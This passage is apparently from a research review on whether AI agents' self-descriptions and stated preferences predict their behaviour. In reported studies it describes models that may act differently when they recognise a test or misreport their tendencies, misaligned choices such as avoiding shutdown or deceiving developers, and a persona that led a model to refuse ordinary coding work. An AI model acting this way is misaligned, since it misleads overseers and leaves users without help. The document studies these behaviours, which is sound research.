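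Another possibility is that safety training keeps models from reporting all they know about themselves. Something like this happens on PropensityBench, where every model predicted a rate of 0 for itself in every condition. With the exact items, models' predictions about themselves correlated with behaviour at +0.06, and their predictions about AI agents in general at +0.43. The models evidently had useful information that didn't show up in their answers about themselves, but they could apply it to AI agents in general, so it wasn't knowledge of their own peculiarities.

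Blandfort and Pawar also tried a technique that survey researchers use for sensitive topics. The model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show. Comparing its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives a rate for that behaviour, without the model admitting to it. Across four evaluations, these rates did not correlate with actual behaviour (0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to +0.10). Asking in slang, with a reminder that models do such things all the time, raised one model's correlation on PropensityBench to +0.47, but the same prompt didn't work for other models. These results count against suppression as the general explanation, though they can't rule out that a model consistently misreports on purpose.

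The study doesn't control for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better in tests could describe its ordinary behaviour correctly and still score badly, because the study measured only its behaviour in tests. GPT-5.5, for example, never used a forbidden tool in the ten PropensityBench test conditions, either because it wouldn't do so anywhere or because it recognised the test. Blandfort and Pawar exclude such cases because a constant rate can't be correlated with anything, so a model gets no credit for correctly answering "never". The item-by-item questions reduce the problem of evaluation awareness somewhat, because they show the model the test itself and ask what it would do there.

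Poorly framed questions are another possible cause. Adding a full description of how the evaluation worked didn't improve the self-reports and sometimes made them less informative. Gemini's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75 per cent to 0 once the description specified that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points.

Earlier studies had mostly used personality questionnaires written for people, which may ask about the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) instead used 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras grouped the answers into five traits and compared them with human ratings of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. The mean correlation was 0.09,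 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its interval included zero, and self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

Unlike Blandfort and Pawar's study, Contreras's tests whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than other models really are, so a self-description that all models share can't contribute to the correlation. The models' self-ratings were stable and differed from one model to the next, which complicates the claim that self-descriptions are generic. But a distinctive self-description can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

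Within a single conversation, the framing of a question can greatly affect how well a model's answer predicts its behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models either broad personality questions or questions about their intentions and attitudes in a specific task, then had them do the task. For risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at +0.40 on average, about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. Answers to the broad questions predicted almost nothing. On a test of implicit bias the relation was negative (−0.59), so a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses.

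In that experiment, the model could see its earlier answers while it did the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relation held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour wasn't consistent from one conversation to the next, so there was no stable tendency for a self-report to describe. The manager's situation is usually closer to this second version, because she questions the agent in one conversation and it does its work in another. The study also had no generic-subject control, so it doesn't show whether the remaining relations reflect knowledge of the particular model.

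### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

A related dispute concerns a model's stated preferences, which are what it claims to favour, and its revealed preferences, which are what it favours when choosing in concrete situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposed a formal way to measure the gap between them, but had to leave Claude, one of only three models in the study, out of that analysis because Claude stayed neutral so often that it had no consistent stated preferences.

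Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap* that the measured agreement between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on whether it can give neutral answers. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in dilemmas where those values conflict. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer affected the stated ranking. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to give a reliable ranking.

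A single figure for the gap therefore depends on the questions as well as the model. The 0.7 is more relevant to an agent that must pick an action, and it suggests that strong stated preferences can help predict what the agent will do. An agent that can stop and consult its user is closer to the last version, where a ranking of values is little help in predicting its behaviour.

The best evidence that stated preferences predict behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave five frontier models pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a set of 72, and ranked the recipients by the models' choices. In separate queries, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support. The ranking from this advice correlated with the first ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more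 often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The models weren't instructed to act on their preferences and couldn't see their earlier answers.

These correlations are far higher than the averages Blandfort and Pawar found for models' predictions about themselves, but behaviour in these tasks is easier to predict from what a model has stated. Asking which recipient a model prefers is similar to asking which one a user should support, and both questions call for a choice between the same two names. Blandfort and Pawar asked for the rate of a behaviour that many models tend not to admit. Their results improved from +0.04 to +0.22 when they asked which of two situations would make the behaviour more likely, instead of asking for a percentage.

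Slama and colleagues also didn't test whether one model's preferences predict another model's advice. If all five models rank the recipients alike, a model's stated preferences could predict its advice almost perfectly without revealing anything specific to that model. Two sources give some reason to expect similar rankings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let twenty models from ten providers choose tasks that they then had to perform, and found that their preferences converged. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about choices between outcomes such as saving human or animal lives, also describes models' preferences as similar. Neither used Slama and colleagues' recipients, so this explanation remains untested for their results.

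The link was much weaker for the quality of a model's work. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relation. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for its favourites. Slama and colleagues found no effect on two sets of agentic tasks, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap in seven other models. A single ranking of outcomes predicted an average of 94 per cent of each model's further choices, yet the preferences failed to work as incentives.

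If the coding agent states that it prefers one supplier, the manager can reasonably expect it to recommend that supplier to customers, but she has much less reason to expect it to repair more of that supplier's bugs.

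## Descriptions that change the behaviour they describe

A description can match an agent's behaviour because the description helped to produce that behaviour. Suppose the coding agent asks before deleting files in 40 of 100 cases. Its developer adds the line "this agent always asks before deleting files" to the prompt, and the rate rises to 90 of 100. Adding this false line made it nearly true. This is the strongest reason to think that a description could supply more than a prior, because the line changed how the agent behaves as well as how it is expected to behave.

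The line's effect is the 50-point rise, and its remaining error is the 10 cases where "always" is still wrong. A description can therefore have a large effect on behaviour and still be false. It is self-fulfilling to the extent that it brings behaviour closer to what it describes.

A description can change an agent's behaviour if the model is trained on it, either in pretraining, when the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, or in later training on documents about its character. It can also do so if the agent reads it in a prompt or memory file while working.

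### Text about AI in pretraining

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training on Pangolin included no German replies. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model acts on a fact from its training that isn't in its prompt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar result from 2025, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it could tell that it was being evaluated. In both cases, the statements probably affected when the model used a skill it already had.

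In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether general discussion of AI has a similar effect. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most of its discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems choose misaligned actions in the documents for one model and aligned actions in those for the other.

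Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a scenario and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not like those in the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

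| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions matters most, because the model hadn't seen documents written for those scenarios. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

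The evidence that negative descriptions make themselves true is weaker. The extra documents on misaligned AI had no effect on results on the textbook questions, and after post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. However, when Tice and colleagues added such documents only late in training, the increase in misaligned choices persisted after post-training.

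Tice and colleagues measured models' answers about actions. They say their questions measure how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. Their models were too small for long tasks with tools, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would act on its better answers.

The models trained on the aligned documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks. Some of that drop may be chance, since each model was trained only once. The documents were about good conduct, not skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on documents about highly capable AI systems would make a model more capable.

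### What developers intend

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a reason why such text could affect behaviour. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what many kinds of character would write, including real people, fictional robots and existing AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, every training example and every plain statement about the Assistant is evidence about what it is like. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious.

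If this account is right, a model's prior about its own behaviour influences that behaviour, whereas a weather forecast doesn't influence the weather. The model produces the Assistant's next words from its expectation of what the Assistant would write, so text that changes the expectation also changes the behaviour.

Some developers write text to shape how their models behave. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution that sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. How closely a model matches such a document depends on the rest of its training. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good AI role models to training data, though they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account explains.

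### When later examples contradict the description

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the effects of such documents last through later training. The models had to choose one of five ships for a trade route. Before post-training, some models trained on synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven clauses, and others trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice of ship, so the examples couldn't show which motive was right.

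Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after reading about it, and chose the most profitable ship 92 per cent of the time after reading about profit. Here the documents determined which motive the model followed, which the examples had left open.

This effect was easy to undo. When 164 of the examples (2 per cent) favoured profit, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The opposite change cut the profit model's rate of profitable choices from 92 to 46 per cent. In ordinary conversation, though, the charter models with and without the contrary examples both showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at similar rates. They would give much the same answer if asked whether they put rules before profit, although the model without the contrary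 examples followed the charter seven times as often.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the later examples didn't cover. In another test, every example followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller model's from 26 to 37 per cent. Some of the documents showed dispatchers obeying those two clauses in particular cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced these documents with general descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank in both models, so part of it had come from the examples in the documents.

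The training method also mattered. In a third model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement, which rewards successful choices. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable ship.

These results can be reconciled with the lasting effect that Tice and colleagues found. The safety examples in Tice's post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, and did little to contradict the documents about deception and power-seeking. Both studies are consistent with the idea that descriptions guide behaviour where later examples don't determine it, and lose much of their influence where later examples contradict them. Baines and colleagues used an invented task and simplified post-training, and they caution that leading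 developers may use different methods.

### Expert personas in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still describe it in the prompt. A prompt that calls an agent an "expert software engineer" is weak evidence that the agent is good at its job, but the description would be worth including if it made the agent better at that job.

Telling a model that it is an expert sometimes improves its performance. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models expert roles on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37 per cent of tasks when the role fitted the topic of each question, such as "expert in ancient history" for a question about that period. Narrower roles, such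 as an expert in Minoan civilisation, hurt Gemma-2-27B's performance on 22 per cent of tasks, twice as many as they helped.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that describing a model as an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 71.6 per cent to 68.0 with a very short description and 66.3 with a long one. But describing the model as a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get around safeguards, from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent.

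This is the most direct evidence that descriptions change a model's dispositions more readily than its capabilities, but the comparison varied the description as well as the outcome. A safety monitor's role is close to an instruction to refuse, whereas "expert" includes no instructions for answering an exam question. The effect also depended on earlier training. Hu and colleagues tested two models that had lost their safety training when their developers trained them on another model's reasoning, and these never refused under any persona.

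An expert role can also make answers look better without improving them much. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without such roles on 1,140 questions. The overall differences were small. Answers written in an expert role seemed more expert but were less direct and harder to read. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that personas don't uniformly improve performance.

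### The librarian who wouldn't code

In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks, with five attempts at each task under each prompt. The prompts contained either no persona or a short biography of a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer or a research librarian. The librarian's biography reduced performance the most, even though it didn't mention code or how to respond to requests for it.

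With the librarian's biography, Opus's average share of tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. In 55 of 60 responses, it added a disclaimer, such as saying it was a librarian and not a software developer, and 12 responses contained no code. If all 12 scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 0.84, so most of the fall came from not attempting the task. The biography therefore mainly changed Opus's willingness to write code, not its ability. GPT-5.5 gave no such disclaimers, and its score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

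The engineer personas changed Opus's style without improving its score. With the minimalist persona, Opus wrote code that was 30 per cent shorter and scored 0.90. With the thorough engineer persona, its code was 16 per cent longer and scored 0.87. The minimalist's biography mentioned that his code tends to be short, so some of the reduction in length may have been ordinary instruction-following.

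These results are weak evidence that descriptions lower performance more easily than they raise it, because a score of 0.92 leaves room for a gain of only 0.08. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report losses of almost 30 points from irrelevant details such as a name or favourite colour, but this figure comes from the worst result among twelve names or six colours. Taking the worst of several results makes losses easier to find than gains.

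It is still plausible that unflattering descriptions lower a model's performance more than flattering ones raise it, because a model can decline a task or imitate someone less able, but a description can't give it a skill that its training didn't provide. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some signs of this imitation in the largest Llama and Gemma models, where accuracy often rose with the persona's level of education, from "uneducated" upwards. None of these studies compares equally strong flattering and unflattering descriptions on tasks with equal room to improve or get worse, so the asymmetry remains a hypothesis.

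### When memory outlasts the description

Some agents can edit the file that contains their self-description. In a simulation called *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents in a world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed original profile and a current one that it could rewrite after reflecting on its memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, including 27 against self-deception. One agent, Hale, rewrote its profile five times in one run without completing a trade. Ng and colleagues caution that a changed profile doesn't show that an agent's actions have changed.

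*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested the reverse case, in which someone restores an agent's original description after it has built up memories under a different one. The original asked for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited version asked for quick, decisive ones. While the edited version was in place, the agent also dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store those interactions in memory. A judge model then rated how decisive its answers were on five difficult workplace problems, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information.

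| Self-description | Memory | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty | 2.0 |
| Edited | Empty | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited description | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Built up under the edited description | 5.4 |

Editing the description raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam restored the original. The agent's answers also fitted its restored description much less well than at the start (3.6 compared with 7.0). Anyone who read only the description would have expected the old, careful behaviour.

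The experiment used one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with the related GPT-4.1 as the judge. It also doesn't show that the edited description caused the lasting change, because the memories contained evidence that users wanted quick answers. An agent with the original description might have become just as decisive after meeting the same users. Tallam would need to test such an agent to distinguish between the two explanations.

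A later pilot used two models from different providers, ten tasks and no judge. It used numerical representations of the text to measure how far each answer was in meaning from the agent's original answer. The memory consisted of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. After Tallam restored the description, the answers were on average 78 per cent as far from the originals for one model, and 80 per cent for the other, as they had been with both the edited description and the memory. But adding 50 unrelated items to a prompt could change the answers by itself. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate this effect from a lasting influence of the edited description, and plans a larger study that controls for it.

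### Commitments and forecasts

One philosophical argument holds that some self-descriptions shouldn't count as predictions. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", that mistake is in the record. An expression of intention is like the shopping list, so a failure to act on it doesn't show that it was a bad forecast.

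In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that a person can often answer the question "what will you do?" by deciding what to do, without studying evidence about himself. He discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution only as a psychological fact to weigh against his record of relapses, he no longer treats the decision as his to make. On this view, an agent that says "I will ask before deleting files" might be committing to ask, and its behavioural record can't prove in advance that it won't.

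The argument is right that the same words can be used in two different ways, but the agent's behaviour still needs to be checked. If the agent says it will ask before deleting files and then deletes one without asking, the fault may lie in its conduct rather than its statement, but the file is still gone. Someone deciding whether to give the agent access needs to know how often it keeps such commitments. If it has asked first in 45 of the last 50 cases, that record is better evidence than the wording of its promise.

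A commitment also needs some way to influence the later action. People usually remember their promises, but an agent may make one in a conversation that it can't see when it does the work. The promise can't guide the agent unless someone copies it into the agent's prompt or memory. Even an agent that knows its rules may not follow them, as with the models that quoted the charter and then chose profit. Commitments also apply mainly to dispositions. An agent can commit to trying to repair a concurrency bug, but it can't make the repair work by deciding to.

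### Changing the text and measuring again

We can test whether a description informs the agent about its behaviour or causes that behaviour by changing the text, holding everything else fixed and measuring what the agent does. Suppose the coding agent's prompt contains the line "asks before deleting files nine times in ten". The table shows four possible results, with invented figures for how often the agent asks first.

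| Role of the line | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Informs only | 90% | 90% |
| Causes the behaviour | 40% | 90% |
| Has an effect but is still wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Neither informs nor causes | 40% | 40% |

Measuring the agent only with the line can't distinguish the first two cases, because the description is accurate in both. Tests with and without the line should use the same model version, tools, memory and tasks. They should also include a prompt with an irrelevant line of similar length, since even a name or favourite colour can affect performance. For an agent with memory, each description should be tested with an empty memory and with the same set of stored memories, because the description and the memories may change each other's effects.

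The company would need more attempts to detect a smaller effect. With 100 attempts for each version, the difference between a rate of 40 per cent and one of 90 per cent would be unmistakable. The company would need about 680 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

This test takes little compute for a line in a prompt, but for pretraining text it means training another model. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. An agent's developer will therefore usually know much less about the effects of pretraining text than about the effects of the prompt.

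The result also affects how long a behavioural record remains useful. If the line about deleting files only describes the agent's behaviour, the company can remove it and still rely on the old record. If the line causes the behaviour, removing it could return the agent to asking in 40 per cent of cases while its record still showed 90 per cent. The company should therefore store each trajectory with the prompt and memory the agent had at the time, so that it can tell which parts of the record still apply.

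## Whether a model has inside access to its own behaviour

Anyone who has an agent's description and its log can learn as much from them as the agent can. The agent might be able to learn more from its model's own computation. A language model chooses each word by turning its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforming them layer by layer until it has a probability for every possible next word. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. If the coding agent's activations showed that it was about to give up a correct diagnosis, the agent might be able to report this before anyone saw it happen.

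An accurate report of this kind isn't enough to show privileged access, because an outsider might be able to give the same report from the text alone. For example, models can sometimes infer their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which Song and colleagues gave a different model the same prompt and the text written in response. That model inferred the temperature just as well, so the text contained the information needed to infer it.

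### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a general test. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as its second letter or whether it was an even number, without letting it write the answer or reason in text first. They then gave the model the prompt in a separate conversation to see what it answered.

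Binder and colleagues finetuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of questions about its own answers, and GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's answers. If the examples contained everything needed to predict Llama, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's answers at least as well as Llama did, because it was the more capable model. They then swapped the roles and tested both models on types of prompt that weren't in the training.

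| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general capability can't explain the result. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. But the models needed the training, because before it they predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer.

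In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The self-model changed with the behaviour even though nobody told the model what had changed, which comes close to grounding without a behavioural record.

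Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, though they didn't look inside the models to check. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and pick out the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer answers, since a single forward pass probably can't simulate a whole film review. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response.

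The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which was the question closest to the manager's. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks where self-prediction worked have no practical use, because it is easier to run the prompt and read the answer.

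### Describing a trained habit

In the Pangolin experiment, a model learned a behaviour from a description of it. The reverse can also happen. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models to behave in a certain way and that the models could then describe the behaviour, although nobody had trained them to. For example, a model might learn from examples to choose a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and then answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety.

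Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce this effect. They used adapters, which add a small trainable part to the model and leave its original weights unchanged. A layer normally multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, and the adapter adds *BAx* to the result, apart from a scaling factor. In a rank-1 adapter, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row, so *Ax* is one number and the adapter always adds a multiple of *B*. It can therefore change the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

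They trained models to take risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to make a user say a target word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. They also tried replacing the adapter with a single vector, added the same way for every input. The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched the trained behaviour. The rank-1 results come from the best layer for each task.

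| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One fixed vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The success of the fixed vector suggests that a push towards something like "risky" could affect both the options the model chooses and the word it picks to describe itself. The self-description would then be accurate because it shares a cause with the behaviour, and the model wouldn't need to observe or remember its choices. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When they applied a vector from one task to questions about the other, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers fitted. This counts against the model having a general ability to observe its own habits.

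The scoring doesn't show whether the models knew how strong their habits were. "Risk" would fit a model that takes every gamble as well as one that takes seven in ten. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel describe in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), came closer to measuring this. Plunkett's team finetuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision, and the models could then state those weights accurately. In both cases, though, the researchers deliberately trained in a distinctive habit, so the results don't show that models can describe the tendencies they pick up in ordinary training. The self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected suggest that they mostly can't.

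### Reporting an injected concept

Another test for inside access is to change a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and treated the difference as a vector for the concept of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered.

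To succeed, the model had to say it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20 per cent of the time. The ordinary versions of the models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing.

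Opus therefore missed about four injections in five even under the best conditions, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. In one failure, after he had injected the concept of an ocean, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". It did worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that case, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Anthropic published *Signs of introspection in large language models* about this work in October 2025, so the results don't cover more recent models.

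In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to. The model normally said it was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. So the model seems to use its earlier activations when judging whether it meant to do something, and a researcher who alters them can make it claim an intention it never had.

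Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an injection may show only that the model can detect that something is odd. They added trials with no injection in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms, often labelled these trials as injections too. When they offered "manipulated through the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

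This shows that a correct "yes" is weak evidence that a model is monitoring its activations, at least in these open models. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's models, which outsiders can't alter. Opus also named the right concept in its successful trials, which a general sense of oddness can't explain by itself. But an injected vector also pushes the model towards related words, so a sense of oddness followed by that push might produce the same answer. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

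Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model appears to learn to read its own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B sentences about good and bad actions, each labelled using the model's activations, and had it label new sentences. The model could do this, but the labels followed the meaning of the sentences, so it might have learned only to recognise bad actions. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels in a way that broke this link, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier given only the input did as well as the model.

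Singh and colleagues' standard for introspection requires that a model have privileged access to its internal state and represent that state as its own. A program that prints a warning whenever some number gets too high would fail the second requirement. But a warning that reliably came before failures would be useful to the manager however the agent produced it.

### Explaining its own computations

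Models get better at reporting on their internal workings if researchers train them for it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used interpretability tools to find out how a model worked, then trained copies of that model and other models to predict the findings. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered exam questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: B". The trained models had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A copy of Qwen got both right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the training, Qwen scored 8.9 per cent.

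The advantage was smaller in a task about the effects of replacing part of Qwen's activations with activations from a different input. Qwen scored 64.0 per cent and Llama 54.1 per cent, so even with training, about one in three of Qwen's explanations was wrong.

In a third task, the models had to describe what kind of input activates a given direction inside Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, scored 77.0. Much of the copy's advantage over Qwen3-8B may therefore come from its similarity to the model being described, since a model can more easily interpret activations that resemble its own. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger but scored only 63.9. Its score rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a mapping from the smaller model's activations to those of the larger one.

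Song and colleagues found much the same for judgements about language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage in that experiment to similarity between models.

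Similarity might also explain part of Binder and colleagues' result. They compared Llama 3.1 70B with OpenAI's models, and a model closely related to Llama might have predicted its behaviour much better than GPT-4o did. Whether this would count against privileged access depends on which models count as outsiders. A closely related model that can run nearly the same simulation is hardly an outside observer, but its success would show that the information isn't available only to the model itself. This would help the company, because it could use a closely related model to check the agent's reports.

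### Predicting its own mistakes

For the coding contract, the agent needs to know whether it will be right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict this about itself better than another model can. They finetuned Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, without seeing its answers, and finetuned Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were 77.6 per cent accurate and Qwen's 78.2 per cent.

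These two figures show no advantage for Llama. They also don't show that either model had learned much about which questions Llama would get wrong, because Llama gets about 78 per cent of the questions right and always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen judged it more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues think this is because Qwen knows more of the correct answers. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know about a bug may be unable to see what is wrong with its own repair, while a more knowledgeable reviewer can.

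Xiao and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight different models, and called the result a generalized correctness model. It distinguished Llama3.1-8B's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained only on Llama3.1-8B's answers. For Gemma3-27B, the corresponding figures were 0.87 and 0.81. Training on other models' graded answers thus improved predictions about a particular model, which fits the finding that the cross-model mean predicts dispositions well. The skill transferred less well to new sets of questions than to new models.

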